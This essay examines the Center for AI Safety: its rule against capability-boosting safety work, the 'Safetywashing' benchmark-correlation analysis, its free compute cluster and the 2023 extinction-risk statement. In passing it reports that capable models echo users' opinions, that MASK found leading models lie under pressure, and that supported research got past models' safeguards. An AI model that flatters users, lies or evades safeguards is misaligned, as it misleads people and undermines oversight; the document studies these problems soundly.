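Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. Waiting only works if safety researchers can get access to the systems and to the computers that run them. Hendrycks and Mazeika also respond to the argument that a well-meaning lab must race ahead of its competitors, saying that the lab may not be able to keep its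 lead and that spending more on safety may reduce risk further.

On its *CAIS AI Safety Research* page, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now rules out work "which improves safety as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". This excludes building a better model and counting the safety gains that follow. The rule does not forbid measuring capabilities or mention capability gains that come as a side effect of safety work, which were the main concern in 2022. CAIS also drew on the agenda when deciding who could use its computing cluster.

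### From a rule to a number

The 2022 test applies to a single method. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Hendrycks came up with the idea for the paper and made the main decisions about its framing. For most of the safety research areas it covers, the paper lists arguments for and against working on them, and many on both sides are plausible. It concludes that only measurement can settle which areas are distinct from capabilities.

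The method has three steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score.
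3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to attack |
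|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −2.0 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0.0 | 44 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.5 | 48 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 61 | 40 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first principal component weights them equally, at 1/√2 each. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean on both, so its score is (−1.41 − 1.41)/√2 = −2.0. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

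ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resistance to attack, Σd² = 34 and ρ is −70%. In this example, truthfulness is nearly a second test of capability, whereas resistance to attack gets worse as models improve.

Ren and colleagues analyzed how 26 chat models with openly available weights scored on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. A single component accounted for 71% of the variation in their scores. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They also compared safety results with training compute.

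### Which benchmarks track capability

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The average correlation between two of the capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
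|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
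| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but not on tests of ethical behavior, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

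With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the figures for bias and GCG attacks are compatible with no relationship. The effective sample is smaller than 26 because eight of the models belong to the Qwen1.5 family, but the correlations near 80% are too large for this to matter much.

WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, has a negative correlation because Ren and colleagues count a wrong answer as safe. If they counted right answers instead, the correlation would be +87.5%, higher than for ETHICS. It is reasonable to treat knowledge of biological weapons as a hazard, but this is the researchers' judgement, and the correlation is not evidence for it.

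Sometimes changing the formula is enough to separate a safety measure from capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. Suppose one model always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but when the Brier score is applied to whether each answer is right, the first model gets 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second gets a better score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A measure that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy gives both models zero, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

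### Hendrycks's own benchmarks

Several of Hendrycks's earlier datasets do badly on this test. ETHICS is among the benchmarks most closely tied to capability. ImageNet-A, his set of photographs that classifiers get wrong, has a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may have measured something distinct in earlier models but stopped doing so as models changed.

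ImageNet-C included a measure called relative corruption error, which partly controls for a model's capability by subtracting its errors on clean pictures. Ren and colleagues say that later researchers drifted away from measures of this kind. They take this as evidence that advice on how to use a benchmark has little effect once the benchmark is popular, and that designers should build the correction into the main score.

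In this comparison, MMLU and MATH are part of the definition of capability. The 2022 questionnaire includes questions about whether a project advances tasks that capabilities researchers already work on, whether it helps research on reasoning, and whether people's educational attainment predicts the skill. For both datasets, the answer to all three is fairly clearly yes. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive, and both datasets came out before the questionnaire, but neither would be easy to defend under it.

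CAIS's list of research goes back to 2016 and includes ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, but not MMLU or MATH. It labels three projects from 2025 as capability benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, the puzzle collection EnigmaEval, and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much remote work AI can automate. The current rule permits all three because a test does not itself make a model more capable, even if it might lead other people to do so.

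### Did MMLU and MATH speed up AI?

The argument that the two datasets advanced capabilities rests largely on what Hendrycks and his colleagues have written about benchmarks in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend creating safety benchmarks because they make research goals concrete and attract large numbers of researchers. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers. If safety benchmarks have these effects, a mathematics test should too. Developers did compete on both datasets, and the extra mathematical training that Google gave Minerva contributed to its large improvement on MATH.

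It is much harder to say how much this sped up progress. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build models that could reason and answer expert questions, and they had other tests to aim at, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems also from 2021. Minerva's methods would probably have been worth trying without MATH. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves point out that work on capabilities is not neglected, which suggests that one more benchmark makes only a small difference. But this also weakens the case for a safety researcher building one, since somebody else probably would have.

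The main argument in favour is that people cannot manage abilities they have not measured. The 2021 agenda lists measuring and extrapolating the capabilities of future models as part of monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues cite GPT-3, which gained the ability to do arithmetic as it was scaled up, although nobody had specifically trained it for that. Ren and colleagues add that benchmark results can guide policy. MMLU and MATH served this purpose in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, where they showed that professional forecasters were badly underestimating the pace of progress.

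This is a good defence of the test questions, but a weaker one of MATH's training problems and the easier exercises its creators released with them. Practice material helps developers build better models, and outside observers can measure progress without it.

### When a high correlation is acceptable

A safety benchmark can correlate closely with capability and still measure something important. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, they are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this but advise researchers to give such problems less attention, because larger models will probably improve on them anyway, and to work on problems that will persist or get worse.

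A rank correlation also does not measure the size of the differences between scores. Suppose five models score 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 on a safety test, in order of capability. The correlation is 100%, but the most capable model scores only four points higher than the least capable, while a targeted safety method might add twenty. One of the paper's authors largely conceded this in a comment on the accompanying blog post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, agreeing that a benchmark is less open to safetywashing if scores vary little between models.

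Another difficulty is that the developers of the most capable chat models may also put the most effort into safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on safety scores. This cannot fully explain the TruthfulQA result, because the correlation is still 69.7% among base models.

The criticism of GPQA seems less fair. Its creators wanted questions too hard for non-experts to check, so that researchers could study how people might supervise a system that knows more than they do. Such a study should measure how much a method of supervision helps the supervisor when the model stays the same, and comparing different models' raw scores doesn't test that. Ren and colleagues respond that, in practice, much of the work in this area has turned into improving models' scores on mathematics and question answering.

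The paper also gives an example of a developer ignoring a benchmark's intended use. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers are clear from the context, meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on these clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

### Safety benchmarks since 2024

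A low correlation does not guarantee quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A model that refuses every request will resist every attack but be useless. NESSiE, a recent benchmark, addresses this by giving credit only when a model both withholds information it should protect and provides information it is allowed to share. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) uses NESSiE to show how much results can depend on the choice of metric, since a model may do well on safety and helpfulness separately but still often fail to achieve both together.

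CAIS followed its own advice in March 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. CAIS reported that larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest, and that many leading models that did well on truthfulness benchmarks would lie.

Solanke catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and found that they often use the same name for different measurements. For example, one benchmark's "safety score" reflects whether a model never leaks protected information, while another's is a weighted average of medical risks. Solanke does not count how often this happens. Solanke also classes the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale, which makes it harder to follow another of Ren and colleagues' recommendations, to keep rechecking how closely each safety benchmark tracks capability as training methods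 change.

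## The compute cluster for academic researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022 that safety researchers could let the rest of the field build more capable AI systems and study them afterwards. Studying those systems required computers that few academics had. In February 2023 CAIS began offering academics free use of a computing cluster, a group of linked machines that work together on large calculations.

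### Why academics needed it

Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and must fit in the GPUs' memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB if each parameter is stored in two bytes. The Nvidia A100s in the CAIS cluster have 80 GB each, so running this model takes two of them. Training it with a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also keeps track of how each parameter is changing. That comes to 1,120 GB, or 14 A100s, before counting the training data passing through the model.

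Academics could pay companies to query their models over the internet, but they couldn't look inside those models or retrain them freely. For that they needed a model with public weights and the hardware to run it, whereas company staff could use their employer's machines. "Doing work on AI safety has recently become very cost prohibitive," Steven Basart of CAIS said in *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, which supplied the cluster's storage software. He argued that researchers should pool their resources rather than each spend millions on equipment. Universities also struggled to find space, electrical power and staff for their own clusters.

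The shortage was uneven, so academics' need for CAIS's help depended a lot on where they worked. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster* lists 158 GPUs for computer science researchers as of May 2026, with 8,032 GB of memory in total. The 256 A100s that CAIS advertised have 20,480 GB, about two and a half times as much. According to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI opened a cluster of 40 H100s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, in autumn 2024. But Harvard's Kempner Institute has 384 H100s and 144 A100s, and lends faculty up to 64 GPUs for 30 days.

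### How the cluster works

The cluster runs on Oracle's cloud machines. CAIS's application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, describes 256 A100s with links of 1,600 gigabits per second between machines. At that speed, the 140 GB model above could move from one machine to another in under a second, compared with about 19 minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection. Fast links matter because machines training a model together have to exchange data constantly.

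According to the Center for AI Safety's user guide, *Getting Started*, a professor or other lead researcher first asks CAIS for access. Approved users log in remotely and submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that allocates the GPUs. Some run many small simulations at once, each on one GPU, while others need several GPUs for a single language model.

Storage became a bottleneck as the number of users grew. Training jobs constantly look up files, and Oracle's standard storage service could not keep up. Several researchers would each keep a copy of the same dataset, and one unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of artificial data. Meanwhile, about 70% of the storage built into the GPU machines was unused. CAIS switched to WEKA's software, which pools those built-in drives, and set a storage quota for each researcher. WEKA reports that storage costs fell by 90% and performance improved fivefold.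 These are the vendor's own figures, though Basart also vouches for the cost saving.

### What it would cost to rent

In a year, 256 GPUs running around the clock provide 256 × 24 × 365 = 2,242,560 GPU-hours. The prices below are assumptions, since rental rates vary with the provider, contract length and date.

| Assumed price per GPU-hour | 256 GPUs for a year | 80 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
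| $1 | $2.2 million | $0.7 million |
| $2 | $4.5 million | $1.4 million |
| $4 | $9.0 million | $2.8 million |

The column for 80 GPUs is based on WEKA's description of its software running on "an initial 10-node cluster", or ten machines. Machines of this type usually hold eight GPUs, so ten would hold 80, and 256 GPUs would need 32 machines. WEKA may have been describing only the first part of the cluster to get the new storage.

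CAIS's operating budget for 2024 was $7.2 million. Renting 256 GPUs all year would have cost more than that at any price above about $3.20 per GPU-hour. CAIS must therefore have paid a lower rate, rented fewer GPUs for part of the year, or had some of the cost covered in a way that the budget doesn't show. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, the cluster would have taken up more than half of the budget.

A single project costs less, but many academics still struggle to find the money. Running eight GPUs for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU-hours, which cost about $11,500 at $2 an hour, and a project often needs several attempts.

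Users paid nothing, so the money had to come from CAIS and its supporters. CAIS had nearly $6 million left over from what it raised in 2022, enough for a year's rent at the middle price. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* lists a grant to CAIS for general support, which CAIS could spend on the cluster or anything else. A third possible source is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. It paid for CAIS's SafeBench competition, and Schmidt Sciences grantees later got special access to the cluster. That access is consistent with Schmidt Sciences helping to pay for the machines, but doesn't prove it.

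### Who could use it

CAIS invited applications for research on the safety of machine-learning systems. It pointed applicants to the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and to its online course for suitable topics, but would consider others if applicants could explain how the work would affect safety. Anyone could apply, but CAIS warned on the form that capacity was limited and that places were mainly for professors.

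The Center for AI Safety names 16 academics among those it supports. Nine are assistant professors, who are usually early in their careers and have less money for equipment. Twelve of the 16 work in the United States, including two at Berkeley, and the other four are at Cambridge, ETH Zurich, Tübingen and KAIST in South Korea.

Access later narrowed. CAIS had closed the public application form by April 2025, and it was still closed that November. In September 2025 CAIS still advertised 256 A100s, but the only new outside users it accepted were researchers with a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety, who could apply by email. The user guide was still online in July 2026, and in late November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* listed the cluster among its active projects, with free access for researchers. Researchers without a Schmidt grant might not realise from that description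 how limited access had become.

By then some safety researchers had found computing power elsewhere. For its paper *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the British group Geodesic Research used Isambard, a cluster at the University of Bristol, through the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the acknowledgements, the researchers write that the work would not have been possible without this support. They also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to query those companies' models. Meanwhile, California legislators had proposed a public cluster, CalCompute.

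### Output

CAIS's figures for the cluster come mainly from its annual reviews:

| Date | Researchers | Papers so far |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 200, on 63 projects | 32 |
| End of 2024 | About 350 | 109 |

The Center for AI Safety (2024) counted 77 new papers in 2024, which fits the two totals. It also reported more than 4,000 citations, or about 37 per paper. A few famous papers may account for most of the citations, so a typical paper may have fewer than the average.

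The smaller details are less consistent. Each review names a few papers and gives the number of others, for a total of 27 in 2023 and 75 in 2024, slightly fewer than the 32 and 77 in the text. WEKA's claim that the cluster grew from 30 to more than 200 active researchers is a bigger problem, because at least part of that growth may come from comparing two different measures. The 30 is the average number using the cluster at any one time, while 200 is close to the total number of people whom CAIS had given accounts by November 2023.

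The best-known papers the cluster supported include DecodingTrust, which tested OpenAI's GPT models for toxic language, stereotypes, privacy leaks and other failings, and won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023. Another, "The Reversal Curse", showed that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. For example, a model that has read who wrote an obscure book may be unable to name the book when asked about the author. A third introduced a lie detector for language models, which asks a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers. Other supported work showed that people could get past the safeguards of leading models, and some of it reached the New York Times and discussions in Congress.

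Other work dealt with ordinary computer security. A team of three researchers looked for better ways to detect malicious Android apps. Joined by a fourth, they also assembled a large dataset of flawed source code for training models to find vulnerabilities. Both projects fit under systemic safety in the 2021 agenda.

CAIS's own researchers used its computers too. In "Safetywashing", Ren and colleagues thank a member of CAIS's staff for help with computing. Hendrycks is an author on eight of the roughly 50 entries in CAIS's list of supported papers, so the cluster clearly served many people besides him. Some of those eight also count as CAIS's own research. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) listed DecodingTrust and MACHIAVELLI, the test of ethical behaviour in text games, among its research highlights, and both are on the cluster's list as well. Adding CAIS's research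 output to the cluster's would therefore count some papers twice.

### How many papers would have appeared anyway?

Whether the cluster was worth its cost depends on how much research it made possible, sped up or improved. CAIS's main evidence of these benefits is a 2023 user survey. Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work.

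This is encouraging but weak evidence. CAIS does not say how many labs responded, and labs that got little out of the cluster may have been less likely to answer. Those that did answer may have overstated their need, because they were reporting to the organization that gives them free access. A project that is impossible "in its current scope" might still have gone ahead with a smaller model or fewer experiments, so the responses do not show that 70% of the papers would not exist without the cluster.

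If the 256 GPUs had run throughout 2024 solely for that year's 77 papers, each paper would have used an average of about 29,000 GPU-hours. The real average was probably lower, since some GPUs sit idle and some projects never become papers. A single award from Harvard's Kempner Institute allows up to 46,080 GPU-hours, equivalent to 64 GPUs running for 30 days. A Harvard professor could therefore have done a typical project on the university's own machines, but at a department with a few dozen shared GPUs, the same project could have occupied most of them for weeks.

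The cluster's contribution also varied between papers. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so researchers testing it had to send their questions to OpenAI's computers. They could use CAIS's GPUs only for other work, such as running open models for comparison. But for research on the inner workings of a large open model, the GPUs are the main equipment.

Basart told WEKA that CAIS wanted more people working on AI safety and more safety research done. Counting papers doesn't measure the first goal. The cluster may have had a lasting effect if it persuaded a computer-security professor to start studying language models, even if the professor's first paper was minor. But if it mostly served people who already worked on AI safety, it may have saved them money without changing what they studied. It would be more useful to count how many supported labs had published nothing on AI safety before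 they got access, and how many of those kept working on it afterwards.

### Who chose the topics?

CAIS wrote the course it recommended to applicants and decided who got in, and Hendrycks had led the work on the agenda. CAIS was also trying to persuade the public and governments that AI could be catastrophic. Some of the research it supported was directly useful for that, especially the work on weak safeguards. In its description of one such paper, CAIS notes that the results raise questions about letting outsiders retrain companies' models, which is also a policy issue.

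Free computing can influence academics without anyone interfering in their work. A professor who needs GPUs has a reason to choose a topic from the recommended list, or to describe an existing project in its terms. Professors who rely on CAIS may also be slower to criticise it in public, and neither effect would be visible in the finished papers.

However, the topics were broad enough to leave researchers a lot of freedom. Research on detecting malicious apps does little to support a warning about human extinction, and the reversal curse is a limitation of language models that a sceptic could cite as easily as a campaigner. Much of the agenda was also uncontroversial within machine learning. CAIS more likely drew attention to its preferred problems at the expense of others, such as the effects of AI on jobs, which the agenda hardly covers. Comparing the successful applications with the rejected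 ones would test this directly.

Other providers have their own interests. The UK government decides who gets access to Isambard through its AI Security Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic decide which safety researchers get free credits for testing their models. An academic with several possible sources can turn one down, but CAIS became harder to use as an alternative once new outside users needed a Schmidt Sciences grant, because Schmidt Sciences' choice of projects then determined which of them could request access.

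## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, three months after opening its cluster to academics, CAIS published a one-sentence statement for a general audience. It called on the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

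### Why one sentence

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, then a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, who thought a single sentence would win broader agreement than a longer letter. He had worried about extinction since 2012, when he learned about deep learning from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures. He went to study under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but hardly anyone was thinking about the question. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that, for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated the subject as taboo and feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

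According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is meant to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A hundred professors may each worry about extinction in private but expect their colleagues to laugh. A pollster would learn of the worry from an anonymous poll, but a public list of names also changes what the professors expect of one another.

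Hendrycks thought the field was in roughly this position. He told the New York Times journalist Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or about what to do, could still sign. He said a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. CAIS's benchmark guide had contained similar advice about headline numbers.

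CAIS first shared the sentence with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified every signatory through email confirmation or personal contact. They also had to decide which names were prominent enough to publish.

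All this checking took time. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant complained that people who had signed could not find their names on the list. The participant added that an academic looking for allies gains little from seeing Hinton's name and would rather know who had signed at their own university. A volunteer replied that CAIS had published some new names since the launch and was working through the rest.

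### The signatories

Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed when the statement came out, and neither had any of Meta's leaders. The heads of three of Meta's rivals did sign: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed, as did Dawn Song, one of Hendrycks's supervisors at Berkeley. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia. Several professors at Chinese universities also signed.

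CAIS's list shows 20 of its first 50 signatories with positions at companies that develop AI models. Most of the other 30 worked at universities.

### The pause letter

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's more ambitious open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly.

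| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | Several hundred words | 22 words |
| Immediate demand | A six-month halt to the largest training runs | None |
| Policies | New regulators, audits, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, liability for harm and others | None |
| Signatures | 31,810 in the institute's count | More than 350 at launch |
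| Leading AI companies | Few signatures | The heads of three companies |

The two campaigns had much in common. The institute's staff consulted Bengio and Russell while writing the letter, and both men signed the letter and the statement. The letter's references include *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the 2022 paper in which Hendrycks and Mazeika set out their rule for safety research. But a chief executive who signed the letter would have been promising to halt the company's main project, whereas signing the statement involved no specific commitment.

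The pause letter also attracted forged signatures. Early versions listed Altman and Gates near the top, but Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that an officer of the Future of Life Institute confirmed both signatures were fake. Both men did sign the statement in May. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) attributes the forgeries to an early leak on social media, which let people add names before the institute was ready to check them. It also concedes that some of the real signatories did not agree with everything in the letter, which is hard to avoid in a text with that many demands.

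### What a signature commits someone to

Anyone who signs the statement in good faith accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that people can reduce this risk, and that reducing it deserves worldwide attention. This is a substantial claim that few prominent researchers had made publicly before 2023, but people with very different opinions can accept it.

The clearest example is probability, since one signatory might put the chance of extinction at 50% and another at 0.1%. The second is nearly certain that humanity will survive AI, but a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to eight million expected deaths, enough to justify signing. The sentence gives no date either, so the signatories could have had the next five years in mind or the next century.

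They also disagreed about the remedy, which the 22-word statement did not specify. Altman favoured government licences for makers of the largest models, and a week before the statement he and two colleagues had proposed an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), Krueger, who came up with the statement, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems and says that extinction could be more likely than not.

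The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI deserves as much effort as pandemics and nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the statement and largely took it back two days later. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he does not believe AI threatens humanity with extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and agreed because governments spend so little effort on future pandemics that matching it seemed "a really low bar". He was surprised when the New York Times and the BBC ran headlines about extinction, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word.

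One retraction among hundreds of signatures doesn't discredit the list, but if a reader as careful as Schneier could sign without holding the belief that newspapers then attributed to him, others may have done the same. The statement's examples make his reading easier, because they are pandemics and nuclear war, which most people think humanity would survive.

More precise wording would have attracted fewer signatures. A participant in the LessWrong discussion defended the statement on these grounds, arguing that the more a text contains, the more likely someone important is to disagree with part of it.

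### Counting experts instead of testing models

The statement relied on a different kind of trust from the kind Hendrycks had earned with benchmarks. Someone who doubts a model's score on MMLU can download the questions and run the model again, and as long as the questions are sound, it doesn't matter who wrote them or what they hoped to find. The statement contains no measurements of any model, so it relies on the inference that people who know the technology well would not say such a thing lightly. Readers therefore have to judge the signatories' expertise, their motives and how typical they are of the field.

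A list of signatures is a poor guide to how common the signatories' views are, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign. The same 350 names could come from 400 invitations or from 4,000. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, which also counted those who were unconcerned, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That figure supports the statement's basic claim that more than a handful of people are worried, but it is far from a consensus that disaster is likely.

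*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to learn about them. Either way, the finding weakens the assumption that skill in machine learning makes someone an authority on extinction risk.

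Another participant on LessWrong suggested asking the signatories to rate the probability of each specific danger. This would have made the statement closer to a measurement of their views and shown how much their estimates differed.

### What governments did with it

Politicians responded within days. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on social media by 31 May and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". By 1 June the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had answered a question about it. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said its risks had to be mitigated before people could enjoy its benefits.

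Two leaders later quoted the sentence in full. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament. In that speech, *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) also proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that summarises climate science for governments. On 26 October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the sentence at the Royal Society in London and announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models. The following week, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

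The statement's effects are much harder to establish. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May to discuss regulation, and Altman had told a Senate committee that the risks warranted government intervention. The EU's AI Act was well under way, and von der Leyen traced it to a promise she had made four years earlier for her first 100 days in office. ChatGPT and the pause letter had put AI on the political agenda in the months before CAIS published the statement.

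Sunak's speech is the best evidence of the statement's influence. After quoting the sentence, he told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He then argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of a danger, leaders have a responsibility to act. So he used the signatures as part of his public case for the institute. Only records of the decision or accounts from the people involved could show whether he would have set it up without them. His government also declined to "rush to regulate", so he could accept the sentence without accepting the kind of rules that some of its signatories wanted.

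Smaller uses of the statement are easier to document. One signatory wrote on LessWrong that almost every talk they gave to charities, business leaders and officials included a slide with the statement and some of the signatories' names.

### Whose interests did it serve?

Company leaders had warned that their products might end humanity, but they were still building them. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Critics suspected that the leaders talked of extinction to advertise their products by making them sound extraordinarily powerful. They also suspected that the leaders wanted to encourage regulation, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that might ruin a small competitor.

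The second suspicion had some basis, since Altman openly favoured licences. The sentence contains no rule that could keep competitors out, but a company that helps to warn of the danger may get a say when officials write the rules.

Defenders of the statement replied that the signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, most of whom had no such business to protect, and that Hinton had given up his job at Google before speaking out. This is a good answer to the claim that the statement was a corporate campaign, but a weaker one to the complaint about publicity, because the press gave the executives the most prominence. The warning could also be true even if some of the signatories profited from it. In 2024, critics raised a similar question about Hendrycks himself, over his role in the AI security company Gray Swan.

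Another weakness was that the statement gave no argument for its claim. Roose noted that researchers who expect AI to cause large-scale disruption sometimes don't explain how it would happen. Hendrycks had defended leaving out remedies, but the statement also left out how AI could kill everyone. In June 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published a long paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which covers engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and deceptive AI systems, among other dangers. The paper supplied much of the missing explanation, but the statement's signatories had not endorsed it.

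### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common objection was that the statement would distract from harm AI was already doing. In a reply that Schneier quotes with approval, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they wrote, more urgent problems deserve more weight, such as worsening inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine people's freedom.

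In June 2023 a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Britain's House of Lords later called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries are choosing which danger matters most, while people in poorer countries already live with the effects of misinformation. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts made the same complaint about Sunak's priorities after his October speech.

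Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and called bias, misinformation and cyberattacks urgent. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This principle is a reason to discuss extinction, but it does not settle whether the discussion crowds out other subjects.

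Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on the public. For the study they published as Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific for three online experiments in 2024:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US |
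| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US |

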